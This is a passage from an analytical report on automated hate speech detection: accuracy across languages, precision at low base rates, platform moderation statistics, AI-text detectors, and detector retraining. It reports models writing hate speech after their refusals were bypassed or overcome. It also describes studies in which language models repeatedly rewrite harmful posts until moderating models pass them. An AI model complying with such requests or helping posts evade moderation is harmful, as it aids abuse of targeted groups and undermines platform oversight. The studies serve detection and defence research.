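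A detector with this tendency will flag friends who swear at each other about a late train and allow a politely worded claim that some minority doesn't belong in the country. Ye and colleagues also gave the models worked examples in several languages. The examples helped most of the models catch hate, but several then made more mistakes about harmless swearing.

### Three Ethiopian languages

The evidence so far is mostly about English. Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*, collected comments from TikTok and YouTube videos by Ethiopian public figures who are frequent targets of abuse. Annotators fluent in each language labelled the comments. The five test categories were Afaan Oromo, Amharic, Tigrigna, English, and English mixed with one of the Ethiopian languages. Each category had 1,000 comments, half of them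 hateful. Each model got a definition of hate speech and six labelled examples.

Across ten models, accuracy ranged from 66.4% to 90.5% in English and from 36.5% to 53.9% in the three Ethiopian languages, where random guessing would score 50%. The table shows results for two of the models, as counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Language | GPT-4o: hateful flagged (of 500) | GPT-4o: acceptable flagged (of 500) | Mistral-7B: hateful flagged (of 500) | Mistral-7B: acceptable flagged (of 500) |
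|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 432 | 54 | 498 | 323 |
| Mixed English | 74 | 38 | 467 | 394 |
| Afaan Oromo | 44 | 34 | 448 | 455 |
| Amharic | 107 | 103 | 500 | 486 |
| Tigrigna | 159 | 187 | 479 | 479 |

Mistral-7B flagged nearly every comment in Amharic. Its F1 of 0.67 was the highest in any of the three languages, but flagging all 1,000 comments would have produced the same score. GPT-4o missed most of the hateful comments, and in Tigrigna it flagged more acceptable comments than hateful ones.

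The overall pattern is more reliable than the individual numbers. The paper prints identical results for two different models in both Tigrigna and English, probably because of a copying error. GPT-4o's printed recall in Afaan Oromo doesn't match its other scores, so the table uses the value that does. The instructions were in English, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage, and most of the models were old or small. But the English comments came from the same kind of videos, so missing context can't explain the whole difference. GPT-4o's sharp drop in performance on mixed English is also worrying, because many people in multilingual countries write that way every day.

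Ibrahim and colleagues also asked five models to write hate speech about a person with a particular profile. Three complied at once, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 complied after some initial resistance. The researchers conclude that language models fail to protect these communities while making it easier to attack them. The evidence that they make attacks easier is weaker, because the requests and the printed examples are in English. A model that can't recognise insults in Tigrigna may also be bad at writing them.

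### Why most flags can be wrong

Half the Ethiopian comments and 17% of the tweets about Jews and Israel were hateful. Hate is far rarer on most platforms, so a detector's precision is much lower there.

Take 1,000,000 posts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are hateful. A detector with 90% recall catches 9,000 of them and misses 1,000. Suppose it also flags 5% of the acceptable posts. That sounds like a small error, but there are 990,000 acceptable posts, so it produces 49,500 false positives. Precision is then:

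9,000 / (9,000 + 49,500) = 15.4%

In this example, about 85 of every 100 flags are mistakes. For 90% of flags to be right at the same recall, the detector would have to flag no more than about 0.1% of acceptable posts, instead of about 5%.

A platform can send the flagged posts to human reviewers or raise the threshold for flagging. The second row below assumes that reviewers judge 95% of posts correctly. The third assumes that a higher threshold cuts recall to 60% and the share of acceptable posts flagged to 0.2%.

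| Set-up | Hateful posts removed | Hateful posts left up | Acceptable posts removed | Removals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every flagged post | 9,000 | 1,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| People review every flagged post | 8,550 | 1,450 | 2,475 | 78% |
| Higher threshold, no review | 6,000 | 4,000 | 1,980 | 75% |

Human review gives a much better result than raising the threshold, but reviewers have to look at 58,500 posts. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 490 hours, or a day's work for some 65 people. Raising the threshold takes almost no work and gives nearly the same precision as review, but it leaves four times as much hate online as the original setting did. Automatically removing posts above the higher threshold and reviewing the other flagged posts still leaves reviewers with 50,520 to check. Reviewers also never see the 1,000 hateful posts that the detector missed unless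 a user reports them.

### What the large platforms do

Meta is moving from its older classifiers towards language models. It said in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it would make the change over the next few years and use less human review where the work is easy to automate. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a new system will take over only after it has consistently beaten the existing ones in tests. People will still write the policies and decide the highest-risk cases, such as final appeals over disabled accounts. Meta describes early successes in catching scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but gives no result for hate speech, where the right answer depends much more on context.

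Meta also says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the earlier ones covered about 80 languages. This claim means little without accuracy figures for each language, since GPT-4o "covered" Amharic in the same sense.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts overall precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label a sample of the posts the company has acted on, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties. The method is sound, and the result is far better than the 15% in the example above. But the figures combine most kinds of violation, and precision for hate speech alone could be quite different. Precision can also change suddenly, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses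 that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

Precision also doesn't measure how much hate speech Meta misses, and a company can raise its precision by removing less. Social Media Today made this objection to Meta's 2025 figures, which showed fewer mistakes but also a marked drop in the share of hateful conduct that Meta found before users reported it. A higher threshold for removal would produce both changes, though Meta's policy change that January could explain some of the drop.

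TikTok relies on automation even more heavily. Worldwide, it removed 188.3 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, and automated systems detected 97.4% of the violations, according to allAfrica. In the European Union, it removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of the year, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review, Social Media Today reports. It had 3,738 moderators for the region, 41% fewer than in October 2024. The removal figures cover all kinds of violations, not only hate speech.

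After appeals, TikTok restored about 6.3 million videos in the second quarter, or 3.3% of those it removed. In the first quarter it restored 8.8 million, or 4.8%, based on the totals in IT-Online. These percentages aren't directly comparable to Meta's error rate of 8 or 9%, because Meta checks a sample of its removals, while TikTok counts only mistakes that a user appealed and TikTok then admitted. TikTok's true error rate is probably higher than these percentages.

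Users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, according to European Commission figures that Agence Europe (2026) reported. The 30% is not an estimate of the error rate for all decisions, because users mostly contest decisions they think are wrong.

Evidence about the hate speech that platforms leave up comes mainly from outsiders. In late 2025, organisations with expertise in hate speech sent notices of allegedly illegal posts to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) found that the platforms reviewed most notices within 24 hours, as they had promised. This measures only how quickly they responded, and they often disagreed with the organisations about the posts themselves. All except X regarded a significant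 share of the notices as disputed or mistaken, partly because the organisations had used the wrong reporting channel.

Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes under EU law, reviewed 1,400 platform decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them. *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes* (Davies, 2026) gives overturn rates of 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube, but no figure for X. One case involved Instagram comments that compared Black footballers to monkeys.

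People who file a formal dispute usually have a strong case, so the rate for all reported posts must be lower. But users had reported every one of these posts after the detectors missed them, and the platforms still left them up.

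## How well detectors recognise machine-written hate

Most hate speech detectors were trained on posts that people wrote, so they might miss hate that a language model phrases differently. Another worry is that nobody can tell any longer which posts machines wrote. These problems need different tools, though people often treat them as one. A hate speech detector classifies what a text says about a group, while an AI-text detector estimates whether a machine produced the wording and should give the same result for a chatbot's birthday greeting as for its racist tirade.

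A moderator usually needs to know only whether a post is hateful, because a post that demeans a minority breaks the rules whether the account's owner typed it, had a chatbot polish it or pasted in a chatbot's answer. Whether a chatbot helped write it matters more to someone enforcing a rule about labelling AI content, or to a researcher counting how much hate machines write.

### Eight detectors, six models

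HateBench, a test set built by Shen and colleagues, measures the first ability. They asked six models for positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 identity groups, both with and without instructions meant to overcome refusals. Excluding refusals, the set has 7,838 texts, of which 3,641 are hateful and 4,197 acceptable. About 91% of the hateful texts came from models whose safeguards the researchers had bypassed.

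They then ran eight detectors on the texts and on Measuring Hate Speech (MHS), a collection of human-written comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. For Perspective, they used its score for attacks on identity, not its better-known toxicity score. The table gives the macro-averaged F1, which weights the hateful and acceptable classes equally.

| Detector | All six models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human text |
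|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW (Meta) | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.543 |

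Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors generally work on machine-written hate but work less well on text from newer models. Their main example is Perspective, whose score fell from 0.878 on GPT-3.5's texts to 0.621 on GPT-4's. They infer that detectors can't identify hate from models with a larger vocabulary and greater skill, and that developers will have to keep updating the detectors.

The table supports this less well than it first appears to. All eight detectors did better on the six models' texts overall than on human comments, and all but Perspective did better even on GPT-4's texts. TweetHate, which was trained on 13 collections of tweets, scored barely lower on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-3.5's. It did worst on OPT, at 0.731, although OPT dates from 2022 and writes the weakest text of the six. That is probably because many of OPT's texts are fragments, which the human labellers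 also disagreed about.

### False alarms rather than missed hate

A detector's F1 score can fall because it misses hate or because it flags acceptable text. Shen and colleagues report that Perspective correctly classified 81.5% of GPT-3.5's acceptable texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. These figures and the F1 scores can be used to estimate how many hateful and acceptable texts Perspective flagged.

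| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful texts flagged | 1,010 of 1,079 (94%) | 314 of 321 (98%) |
| Acceptable texts flagged | 78 of 422 (18%) | 390 of 726 (54%) |

Perspective caught a slightly larger share of GPT-4's hate than of GPT-3.5's. Its score was lower on the GPT-4 set than on the GPT-3.5 set because it also flagged more than half of GPT-4's non-hateful text. The different proportions of hateful text in the two sets explain little of the drop, since Perspective would have scored about 0.84 on the GPT-4 set with the error rates it had on GPT-3.5.

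Swearing is the most likely cause of the false alarms. Shen and colleagues found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's acceptable texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. In one example, OpenAI's detector flagged a compliment to women that was full of swearwords. But the instructions they used to overcome refusals also told the models to swear constantly, and GPT-4 seems to have done so while still writing positively about people. Ordinary users of GPT-4 don't get such text unless they ask for it, so the result is weak evidence of how Perspective would treat their posts.

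The weakness that Ye and colleagues found by adding stray swearwords to harmless sentences also appears with real posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) looked at the 0.5% of tweets that the best trained detectors scored as most hateful. On average across languages, 38% of these tweets were profane or aggressive but didn't target a protected group.

Shen and colleagues break down the errors only for Perspective, and the other detectors may have made a different mix of errors on GPT-4's texts. For Perspective, "harder to police" must mean that more posts would be wrongly removed. That would harm the people who wrote them, but it wouldn't help someone using GPT-4 to spread hate avoid detection.

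### The test repeated in 2026

All six models in HateBench date from 2024 or earlier. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with the same six and added GPT-5-nano, gpt-oss-20b and a small Mistral model. GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b wrote no hateful texts in 1,836 attempts each. GPT-4 also wrote none, although it had written 321 for the original study. The Mistral model wrote 1,253, more than any other model.

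Becker and colleagues remark that detectors still perform significantly worse on text from newer models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5-nano's texts contained no hate, so any errors the detectors made on them were false positives.

On the new collection, a newer version of OpenAI's detector had the best F1, 0.891, and the others ranged from 0.725 to 0.835. These scores are less precise than three decimal places suggest, because the researchers had too many texts to label by hand and used GPT-5-mini instead. On the original HateBench texts, GPT-5-mini told hateful from acceptable text with about 86.6% accuracy, the same figure Shen and colleagues reported for TweetHate. The labels were therefore no more reliable than one of the detectors being tested. OpenAI's detector may also have scored higher because it shares tendencies with GPT-5-mini, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge.

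Each detector's threshold was also set to the value that gave the highest F1 on the test texts. A platform can't do this with posts that nobody has labelled yet. Perspective's score dropped steeply on either side of its best threshold, while TweetHate's and Detoxify's hardly changed.

The repeat and the original study agree much more closely than their headline scores suggest, because some of the differences probably come from calculating F1 in different ways. Becker and colleagues' precision and recall show that the F1 in their repeat covers hateful texts only, whereas Shen and colleagues average it with the F1 for acceptable texts. TweetHate's F1 scores on GPT-4's texts, 0.824 in the original and 0.746 in the repeat, are therefore not directly comparable. Perspective's F1 on GPT-4's texts in the repeat, 0.613, matches the F1 for hateful texts alone calculated from the counts in the table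 above.

Becker and colleagues report that nearly every detector wrongly flagged many texts about gay people, including affectionate texts, and that Perspective wrongly flagged 508. That count can't be right as printed, because HateBench has only 222 texts about gay people. It is still believable that detectors flag too many of these texts. When Shen and colleagues masked words one at a time, "gay" affected the results of Perspective, TweetHate and OpenAI's detector more than any other word.

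### Human hate is still the harder test

Newer detectors show the same gap in performance between machine-written and human-written text. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent general-purpose models as detectors on HateBench and on human-written collections. The scores here are F1 scores for hateful texts only.

| Detector | Machine text (HateBench) | Human text (HateXplain) | Human text (MHS) |
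|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.892 | 0.793 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.891 | 0.791 | 0.723 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.890 | 0.816 | 0.658 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.884 | 0.836 | 0.621 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.871 | 0.875 | 0.480 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.843 | 0.756 | 0.578 |

The size of the gap between detectors' scores on machine-written and human-written hate depends on which human-written collection is used. Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well on HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab, as on machine-written text, but far worse on MHS. The researchers had removed the HateXplain posts that annotators labelled offensive but not hateful, which eliminated many of the borderline cases. MHS grades comments by severity, so a detector's score on it depends partly on where the tester sets the cutoff between hateful and acceptable.

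Models may also write hate with less variety than people do. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, had altered versions of Llama 3 and Qwen turn neutral sentences into toxic ones. The models repeated a small set of insults, so a detector that recognises the common ones will catch most of this text.

HateBench's texts are also blunt, as were the requests that produced them. When Shen and colleagues tried more elaborate requests, weaker detectors sometimes did worse, but the best still performed well. Editing a text until a detector passes it is a much more effective way to evade detection. The machine text in *PersonaHate* is more varied, and even people found it difficult to judge. Three annotators disagreed among themselves on 119 of 400 samples. The scores near 0.9 are therefore probably too optimistic for machine-written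 hate that somebody has prepared carefully.

Detectors' scores also vary by target group, which an average does not show. On HateBench, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.928 on texts about Christians and 0.635 on texts about straight people. Perspective scored lower on machine text about gay people (0.667) than on human text about them (0.804), although it scored higher on machine text overall.

Detectors struggle more with unfamiliar subjects than with machine authorship. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tested detectors on hate that arose from recent events. GPT-4o mini's F1 was 0.855 for anti-Asian hate but 0.390 for hostility over face masks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 3% of the mask-related posts. The definition of hate speech may explain some of the low mask-related scores. People who do or don't wear masks are not an identity group in the usual sense, so a detector that follows the United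 Nations wording could reasonably let the abuse pass.

### How AI-text detectors work

Recognising machine authorship is a different task, and the simplest method for it needs no training examples. A language model writes by choosing likely words, so its text should look likely to another language model. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes a detector that runs a text through Llama 3 and averages the logarithms of the word probabilities:

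Score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability that Llama 3 assigned to the first word, p₂ is the probability it assigned to the second word given the first, and so on. The units are often fragments of words. A high average means the text is predictable, which suggests that a machine wrote it.

Commercial detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram use classifiers trained on large collections of human and machine text. Pangram's training data pairs human samples with machine-written ones that closely resemble them, which should stop the classifier from relying on a text's subject.

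The best of these products are now very accurate on long, unedited text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram was the only tool they tested that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 from recent models, Reddit posts among them, and neither made a mistake. With no errors in 200 texts, the true error rate could still be up to about 1.5%.

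Cheaper detectors can be very inaccurate. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of Jabarian and Imas's study, reports that open-source detectors mistook up to 78% of human text for machine writing. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tool it describes.

### Short, edited and paraphrased posts

A short post gives a detector few word probabilities to average. If these varied independently, the random error in the score would shrink with the square root of the number of words, so a 25-word post would have four times the error of a 400-word one. Chicago Booth, reporting on Jabarian and Imas's tests, notes that passages under 50 words tend to be harder to classify.

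Some researchers don't try to classify short texts at all. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, collected 1.4 million LinkedIn posts and dropped every one under 50 words. This removed 29% of the posts, even on a site where people write at length. Half of GPT-4's texts in HateBench had 45 words or fewer, so most would have been too short to be included in this study.

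A better detector can't fully solve the problem of edited text, because it is unclear when such text should count as machine-written. Someone may write an angry post and ask a chatbot to fix the spelling, or give it two bullet points and publish what comes back. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT, and both rarely labelled them "AI". Counting "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results as well raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold, so an operator who wants to catch edited text has to accept many more false accusations.

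Wu and colleagues tested EditLens, an open-weight detector from Pangram and other researchers that sorts text into four classes from human-written to AI-generated. Of 109,355 LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT, it classed 6.56% as AI-generated and only 41.9% as human-written, and put the rest in the two classes between. It classed 23.16% of posts from 2025 and 2026 as AI-generated. If it wrongly gave that label to human-written posts at the same 6.56% rate in both periods, at least 18% of the recent posts were machine-written, but people wrote up to 23% of the recent posts it classed as AI-generated. EditLens is therefore accurate enough to show a trend across a site but far too unreliable to use for penalising an individual.

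*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested whether a detector would do better if it paraphrased every text before scoring it. With paraphrasing, the chance that the detector scored a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human-written one fell from 0.95 to 0.81, where guessing would give 0.5. This happened because the detector depends on wording, and the new wording reflected the paraphrasing program more than the original author.

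Detectors vary widely in accuracy. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested five detectors on 49 paraphrased answers from DeepSeek, and their average accuracy ranged from 3.65% to 95.49%. GPTZero scored 92.61%. Paraphrasing therefore doesn't defeat every detector, but the test set no limit on false positives. *NormDetect* (2026) argues that a platform needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, because people who are wrongly flagged may lose their accounts. At settings that strict, its own improved detector still missed half of the machine-written text when the test included changes such as paraphrasing.

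Retraining a model on real posts also makes its text harder to detect. *When Detection Fails* (2025) found that tweets from ordinary models were completely detectable under ideal conditions, but that retraining GPT-4o on tweets cut detection accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points. GPT-4chan was also retrained on real posts, and anyone building a successor would probably start the same way.

Human moderators can't be relied on to catch what detectors miss. Annotators mistook 59% of the machine-written samples in *PersonaHate* for human writing. Participants in *When Detection Fails* expected AI tweets to be formal, neutral and grammatical, with too many emojis and hashtags, but a crude insult has few of those features.

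### Machine authorship as a sign of abuse

Platforms have little reason to suspect a post just because it is machine-written, since many people besides those running hate campaigns use language models. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a collection of almost a million real ChatGPT conversations, in which help with writing was the most common kind of request. Wu and colleagues also found that authors got slightly more comments and reactions on posts that looked more machine-written than on their other posts. They can't show that AI caused the difference, but authors who notice it have a reason to keep using AI.

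Suppose that a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 are hateful, and that machines wrote 30% of the hateful posts and 10% of the acceptable ones. These figures are invented, and they are generous to the idea, because they make hateful posts three times as likely to be machine-written. Now give the platform a perfect AI-text detector. It flags 3,000 hateful posts and 99,000 acceptable ones:

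3,000 / (3,000 + 99,000) = 2.9%

About 97 of every 100 flagged posts would be acceptable, and the 7,000 hateful posts that people wrote would go unflagged. With a more realistic detector, which has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the share of flagged posts that are hateful would fall only from about 3% to 2.7%. A better AI detector would hardly help, because nearly all the users wrongly suspected of posting hate did use AI. The hate speech detector in the earlier example was not a good one, but about 15% of its flags were correct and it caught 9,000 of the 10,000 hateful posts.

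Machine authorship raises the chance that a post is hateful from 1% to 2.9%. It might be useful alongside stronger signs, such as many new accounts posting on one subject within minutes, but it is not a basis for removing a post.

The mistakes would also affect some groups more than others. Wu and colleagues found higher average AI scores among authors in Brazil, Pakistan and India than in the United States and Britain, though the gaps for Pakistan and India were small. People writing in a second language may use chatbots more, and detectors may also wrongly flag what they write themselves. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026), an exploratory case study, argues that academic prose in a second language has recurrent features that make it predictable, and predictability is one of the main things these detectors measure. A platform that penalised users for machine-like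 writing could silence some of the people its hate speech rules are supposed to protect.

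## Evasion and retraining

Some people who post hate try to evade detectors by changing the text so that detectors pass it but readers still understand it. Evasion is much older than language models. People have long used coded words that look harmless to outsiders. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) cites studies from 2017 and 2018 in which very simple changes to a text made detectors miss hate.

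Evasion becomes an arms race only when each side responds to the other with changes that make the other's last change less effective. *Metis AI* (2026) describes this as a contest "where every solution reshapes the problem". It summarises a 2018 review by Biggio and Roli, who concluded that retraining on attacks already seen can't prevent new ones, because attackers respond to each fix by looking for another weakness.

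If a forum's members use the same code word for years and no detector changes, they are evading detection but not taking part in an arms race. Ordinary changes in language don't count as an arms race either, although they also cause detection errors. Most experiments on evasion let only one side adapt, so they measure a single step in an arms race.

### What language models add

Language models can reword posts automatically and make every rewording different from the last. A person working by hand can produce only a limited number, and a simple program makes the same kind of change each time.

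Shen and colleagues tested attacks on three detectors, using 120 hateful texts that each detector had originally flagged. The strongest attack, which had access to the detectors' scores, got more than 96% of the texts past each detector. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoHarmBench* that, after repeated rewriting, harmful posts passed seven leading language models 80.3% of the time on average.

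The attack in Shen and colleagues' study made between 207 and 329 scored attempts per text on average, depending on the detector. Someone posting on a social network usually learns only whether the post stays up, and can lose their account after repeated removals. When the researchers prepared extensively but allowed themselves only one attempt at the real detector, the success rate fell to between 21% and 51%. They also point out that a detector's operator can easily notice hundreds of nearly identical submissions.

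In a hand check of the altered texts that got past the detectors under the strongest attack, 73% to 93% were still as hateful as the originals, depending on the detector. But a more careful version of the attack still got 85% to 96% of texts past the detectors, and it preserved the hate in at least 95% of those.

Hate speech is easier to get past moderation if the platform uses a publicly available detector. TweetHate, one of the three, is free to download, so anyone can practise against it in private. But the large platforms don't disclose which models they use, and practising against the wrong one is less useful. Jian and colleagues tested three of the moderating models on texts rewritten to get past one of the others, and 49% to 55% passed. The same three models had missed 32% to 37% of the original posts, so rewriting aimed at another model raised the share that passed by roughly 14 to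 21 percentage points. Rewriting aimed at the model itself raised it by about 42 points on average across all seven.

The 80.3% figure is also a poor estimate for hate speech. Jian and colleagues started with 5,002 posts from Chinese platforms that had escaped moderation until users reported them, so they were unusually hard to moderate. The posts covered pornography, gambling, spam and advertising as well as abuse. For abusive posts the average was 62.5%, ranging from 46.8% for GPT-5.5 to 78.6% for GLM 5.1. The rewriting program also received the moderating model's reasons for each decision over 12 rounds, which is more detailed feedback than most posters get.

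Success depended heavily on which model did the rewriting. The researchers mostly used a DeepSeek model because it was less cautious than the leading alternatives. Its rewrites of abusive posts succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro 48.3% of the time, compared with about 1% for rewrites by GPT-5.5. Across all five kinds of content, GPT-5.5 mostly refused, added warnings or wrote something harmless. Refusal training can therefore hinder evasion as well as the writing of hate speech, but only if the evader uses a model trained this way.

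Neither study observed anyone using a language model this way on a real platform. Both also kept the detectors fixed while the attacker adapted, though a platform's operator could retrain them.

### Using machine-written hate as training data

People who build detectors can also use language models to write hate speech in any quantity they need. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used model-written text to address a flaw in collections of real posts, where the names of minorities appear mostly in abuse. In one collection the paper cites, more than 93% of mentions of Jewish people were toxic. A detector trained on such data can score well by flagging the group's name, so it flags harmless posts about the group and misses hate that contains none of the usual words.

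GPT-3 wrote the 274,186 statements in the ToxiGen dataset, which covers 13 minority groups and has roughly equal numbers of hateful and acceptable statements about each. Because of this balance, a detector can infer almost nothing about the right label from a group's name and has to learn from the rest of the sentence. About 98% of the statements contain no slurs or profanity, so the hate in the dataset is mostly implicit. Implicit hate is hard to collect from real posts because people usually find those posts by searching for keywords.

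Hartvigsen and colleagues then retrained two existing detectors on these statements. The table shows the probability that each detector scored a random hateful text above a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Test set | HateBERT, before | HateBERT, after | RoBERTa, before | RoBERTa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames (human-written) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (human-written) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
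| DynaHate (human-written) | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen (machine-written) | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Retraining improved both detectors on every set, but much less on human writing than on GPT-3's. Neither became good at recognising implicit hate written by people. They had probably learned a good deal about how GPT-3 phrases stereotypes.

Mislabelled training data may have limited the benefit of retraining. The researchers labelled each statement as hateful or acceptable according to what they had requested, without checking what GPT-3 wrote. In a small comparison, about 95% of statements requested as acceptable matched their label, but only 68% of those requested as hateful did. If the whole collection is similar, nearly a third of its "hateful" examples are mislabelled, and a detector trained on them could learn to flag some harmless remarks about minorities.

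For PersonaHate, Zhang and colleagues used eight newer models and six automated judges, which voted on whether each text was hateful. The judges' verdict matched that of the majority of human annotators on 87% of a sample of 400 texts. From 791,283 texts about 34 groups, the researchers selected 67,452 for training, again half hateful and half acceptable.

Retraining the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on this set raised its average F1 on four outside test sets from 70.7% to 78.4%. LFTW, the detector from *Learning from the Worst*, gained much less, rising from an average of about 75% to 78%, because its training had already included difficult examples. Where detection was weak for a particular group, training on texts about all 34 groups also worked better than training only on texts about that group.

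Three of the four outside test sets contain posts by people, so the benefit extends beyond machine-written text. It is less clear that the benefit would last. All four sets are older than PersonaHate, the researchers used one of them to choose their voting rule, and the reported gains were measured on texts that nobody had rewritten to get past the retrained detectors.

### People against detectors, in four rounds

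*Learning from the Worst* came closer to an arms race because both sides adapted. Vidgen and colleagues trained a detector on 11 existing datasets, then asked trained annotators to write hateful and acceptable texts that it would misclassify. The annotators saw the detector's classification immediately and adjusted their writing. The researchers then retrained the detector on the new texts and had the annotators try again. In later rounds, the annotators also made small edits that turned hateful texts into acceptable ones or the reverse, which teaches a detector what the label depends on.

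Four rounds produced 41,255 texts. The share of attempts that fooled the current detector fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. The rate barely changed in the last round, but the detector may still have improved, because the annotators were becoming more skilled. Threats were the easiest hate to catch, fooling the detector 18% of the time on average, while implicit attacks fooled it 46% of the time.

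On HateCheck, a separate set of short tests for particular weaknesses, accuracy rose from 60% for the first detector to 95% for the last, though the researchers warn that they had given annotators a list of weaknesses similar to those HateCheck covers. The gains were uneven. The second detector caught 91% of HateCheck's hateful texts but judged only 67% of the acceptable ones correctly, fewer than the first detector had. Later rounds corrected this, and the last detector reached 93% on acceptable texts.

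The gains did not carry over to ordinary posts. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) ran the four detectors on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and averaged their macro F1 over the six years. The first detector scored 0.598, and the versions produced by three successive rounds of extra training scored 0.553, 0.564 and 0.592. The later versions may still resist deliberate evasion better, since these posts were not attempts to fool a detector. But platforms mostly moderate ordinary posts, and texts that annotators invent to beat a detector may be poor examples of them.

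A detector retrained on a new form of evasion also tends to forget older ones, a problem *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tries to address. The system keeps a sample of old examples and trains each new version of the detector to process them as the previous version did. It also uses a language model to suggest what a disguised text probably means. Kang and colleagues report better results than existing detectors and other methods of continual training, but they used a prepared sequence of disguises, so no opponent was adapting to the system.

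An operator also has to notice when a detector starts to fail. *DriftGuard* (2026) argues that a detector's overall results can look stable while it fails on a small, dangerous category of posts. The paper proposes monitoring such categories separately and retraining mainly on examples from them, which takes fewer resources than retraining on everything.

Training against many different opponents seems to help most. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) trained detectors and simulated attackers against each other, then froze the detectors and trained new attackers to beat them. In the worst case, the new attackers evaded the best detector 23% of the time and a conventionally trained one 81% of the time. A detector trained against only one kind of attacker did poorly against the others, and its worst-case evasion rate was 64%. The simulation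 concerned covert influence campaigns rather than hateful text, so the numbers don't transfer. But the specialised detector had a similar problem to the ones in *Learning from the Worst*, which improved only against the opponents they met.

### Switching off the parts that fail

Retraining a detector does not involve examining its internal parts. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, searched inside detectors for the components that attacks exploit. Their main detectors, versions of BERT and RoBERTa, each contain 144 attention heads, which are small parts that combine information from different words. They collected altered texts that had fooled each detector, then switched off one head at a time and measured how many of those texts the detector now judged correctly.

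On Jigsaw, a collection of human-written Wikipedia comments, switching off a single head raised accuracy from almost zero to about 50% for BERT and 70% for RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, switching off one head restored about 24 percentage points of accuracy for each detector. Heads that the researchers identified using half of the texts worked equally well on the other half, to within one point, so the gains carried over to new examples of the same attack. The researchers did not test whether the repair held against an attacker who adapted to it.

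The Jigsaw result is also less relevant to hate than it looks. Only 583 of the attacked comments were toxic, but the attack fooled BERT on 5,026 comments and RoBERTa on 2,415. At least three-quarters of each detector's errors were therefore acceptable comments that it had started to flag. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also found that the heads in question mainly serve to recognise toxic text. A detector that loses some of its ability to flag toxicity will naturally stop flagging acceptable comments.

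How much accuracy the repair loses depends on the mix of comments the detector has to judge. On a natural mix, with few toxic comments, switching off two heads reduced accuracy on unaltered text by no more than 0.6 points. On a mix that was 90% toxic, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by about 37 points. The repair is probably useful against false alarms, but it could make a detector miss more abuse.

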